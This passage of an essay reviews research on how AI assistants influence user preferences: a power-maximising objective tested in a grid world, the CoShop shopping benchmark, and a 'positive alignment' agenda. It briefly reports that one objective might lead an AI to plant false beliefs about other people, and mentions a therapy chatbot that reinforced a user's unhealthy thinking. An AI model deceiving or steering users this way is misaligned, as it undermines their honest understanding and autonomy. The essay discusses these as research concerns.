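where β measures how reliably the person picks what they intend. If β is 2, the answer is about six. With six options, the person picks the intended one 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. With twenty options the figures are 28% and 0.65 bits, and with two they are 88% and 0.63 bits. An AI with this objective would therefore offer options, but not bury people in them. It would also sometimes ask for confirmation before acting on a request, since this catches mistakes.

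Because the measure covers every possible goal, the AI gains nothing by making a person want one goal rather than another. The AI also doesn't have to learn her actual goals or judge whether they are good for her. The measure is therefore the most promising way to keep both neutrality of aim and neutrality of decision.

But a designer still has to list the possible goals and decide how finely to divide them. If the list has one entry for improving a home office and twelve for different kinds of evening out, the AI can add more power by helping with evenings out. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs would help people achieve more of their goals.

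They tested the objective in a small grid world, where a locked door stood between a simulated human and most of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. The result is encouraging, but this task is very different from choosing what to mention in a conversation about desk lamps.

### Helping people form a preference

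Most attempts to limit influence assume that people already have preferences which an assistant might disturb. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that many users don't yet have such preferences. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can give a size, a price and a colour, but may not know that some boots run narrow or that tread depth affects where they can safely walk. Asking them how deep a tread they want is of little use until someone has explained why it matters.

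Saracay and colleagues tested part of this argument on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. They asked each person about ten features, and people who weren't sure could ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which an AI assistant helps 300 simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. Each shopper is based on a real person and has a target item that the person bought or rated highly. At first the shopper knows only a few of their own preferences. Some of the others emerge if the assistant asks a question, but some need an example and some an explanation. After up to five exchanges, the assistant recommends five items and the shopper picks one, using only the preferences they have formed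 by then. The assistant succeeds only if the target is among the five and the shopper recognises it.

None of the five models in the test succeeded more than 56% of the time in any category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it had all the preferences from the start, but 27.6% when it had to talk to the shopper. The models asked many questions but did not volunteer explanations of technical features. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with complete ones, its average score rose from 36% to 46%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores may be out of date, but the case for explaining unfamiliar features doesn't depend on the scores.

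CoShop can't show when such help becomes steering, because its shoppers have a target from the beginning. They can discover that they want it, but no assistant can talk them into wanting something else. This design assumes Plott's optimistic view that people have underlying preferences to find, which real novices may not have. An assistant that showed a novice only wide boots and praised them might also get a clear statement of preference. The 85% and 75% figures count any preference people stated, whether or not it would have lasted until the next day.

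Saracay and colleagues give a good argument against treating silence as neutral. A rule of silence is easy to apply, but it favours people who already know their options. An experienced walker loses little if the assistant volunteers nothing, while a beginner may buy the wrong boots without learning what to ask.

The assistant can't mention everything, though. The average target in CoShop's clothing category has about 37 relevant features, far too many to explain in five exchanges. If the assistant picks the few most likely to matter by the shopper's own standards, it can keep its neutrality of aim, but like the librarian, it is judging what will help.

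### Aiming openly at flourishing

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that developers should accept that role and build AI that actively supports human flourishing. They argue that most AI safety work specifies what a system should avoid, and that a system can avoid everything on the list and still flatter or distract people. They compare this to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a great deal about mental illness before it paid much attention to living well.

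Stating the aim of an assistant's influence lets people challenge it, which is an advantage over leaving the aim unstated. A company that trains its assistant on clicks influences how people live but never has to defend a view of what is good for them. If it said that its suggestions were meant to improve users' health or friendships, critics could dispute that aim and test whether the suggestions achieved it.

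The obvious danger is paternalism, which Laukkonen and colleagues themselves warn against. They want flourishing to be "user-authored", meaning that people and communities decide what the AI should help them become. One user might choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, while another might authorise it to hold them to their long-term goals, as Alice did with fast food. A company could then offer help with flourishing without imposing a single view of it. They present this as a research agenda, not a full solution.

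But a user's choice of aim is also a request, and an assistant can influence it like any other. Suppose a man spends a year taking up an assistant's suggestions for getting more done. When it asks what he wants from life, he says he wants to be more productive. He typed that goal himself, but the suggestions may have influenced it a great deal. As with the eight formal objectives, the designer has to decide which version of him counts.

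The assistant could ask him about his goals before he first uses it, when it has had no chance to influence the answer, and show him that answer whenever he changes his goals. He could then see how much they had changed since he started using the assistant, and he would still be free to change his mind. If the assistant instead held him to his original answer, it would have the same problem as the therapy chatbot that kept encouraging Charlie's unhealthy patterns of thought.
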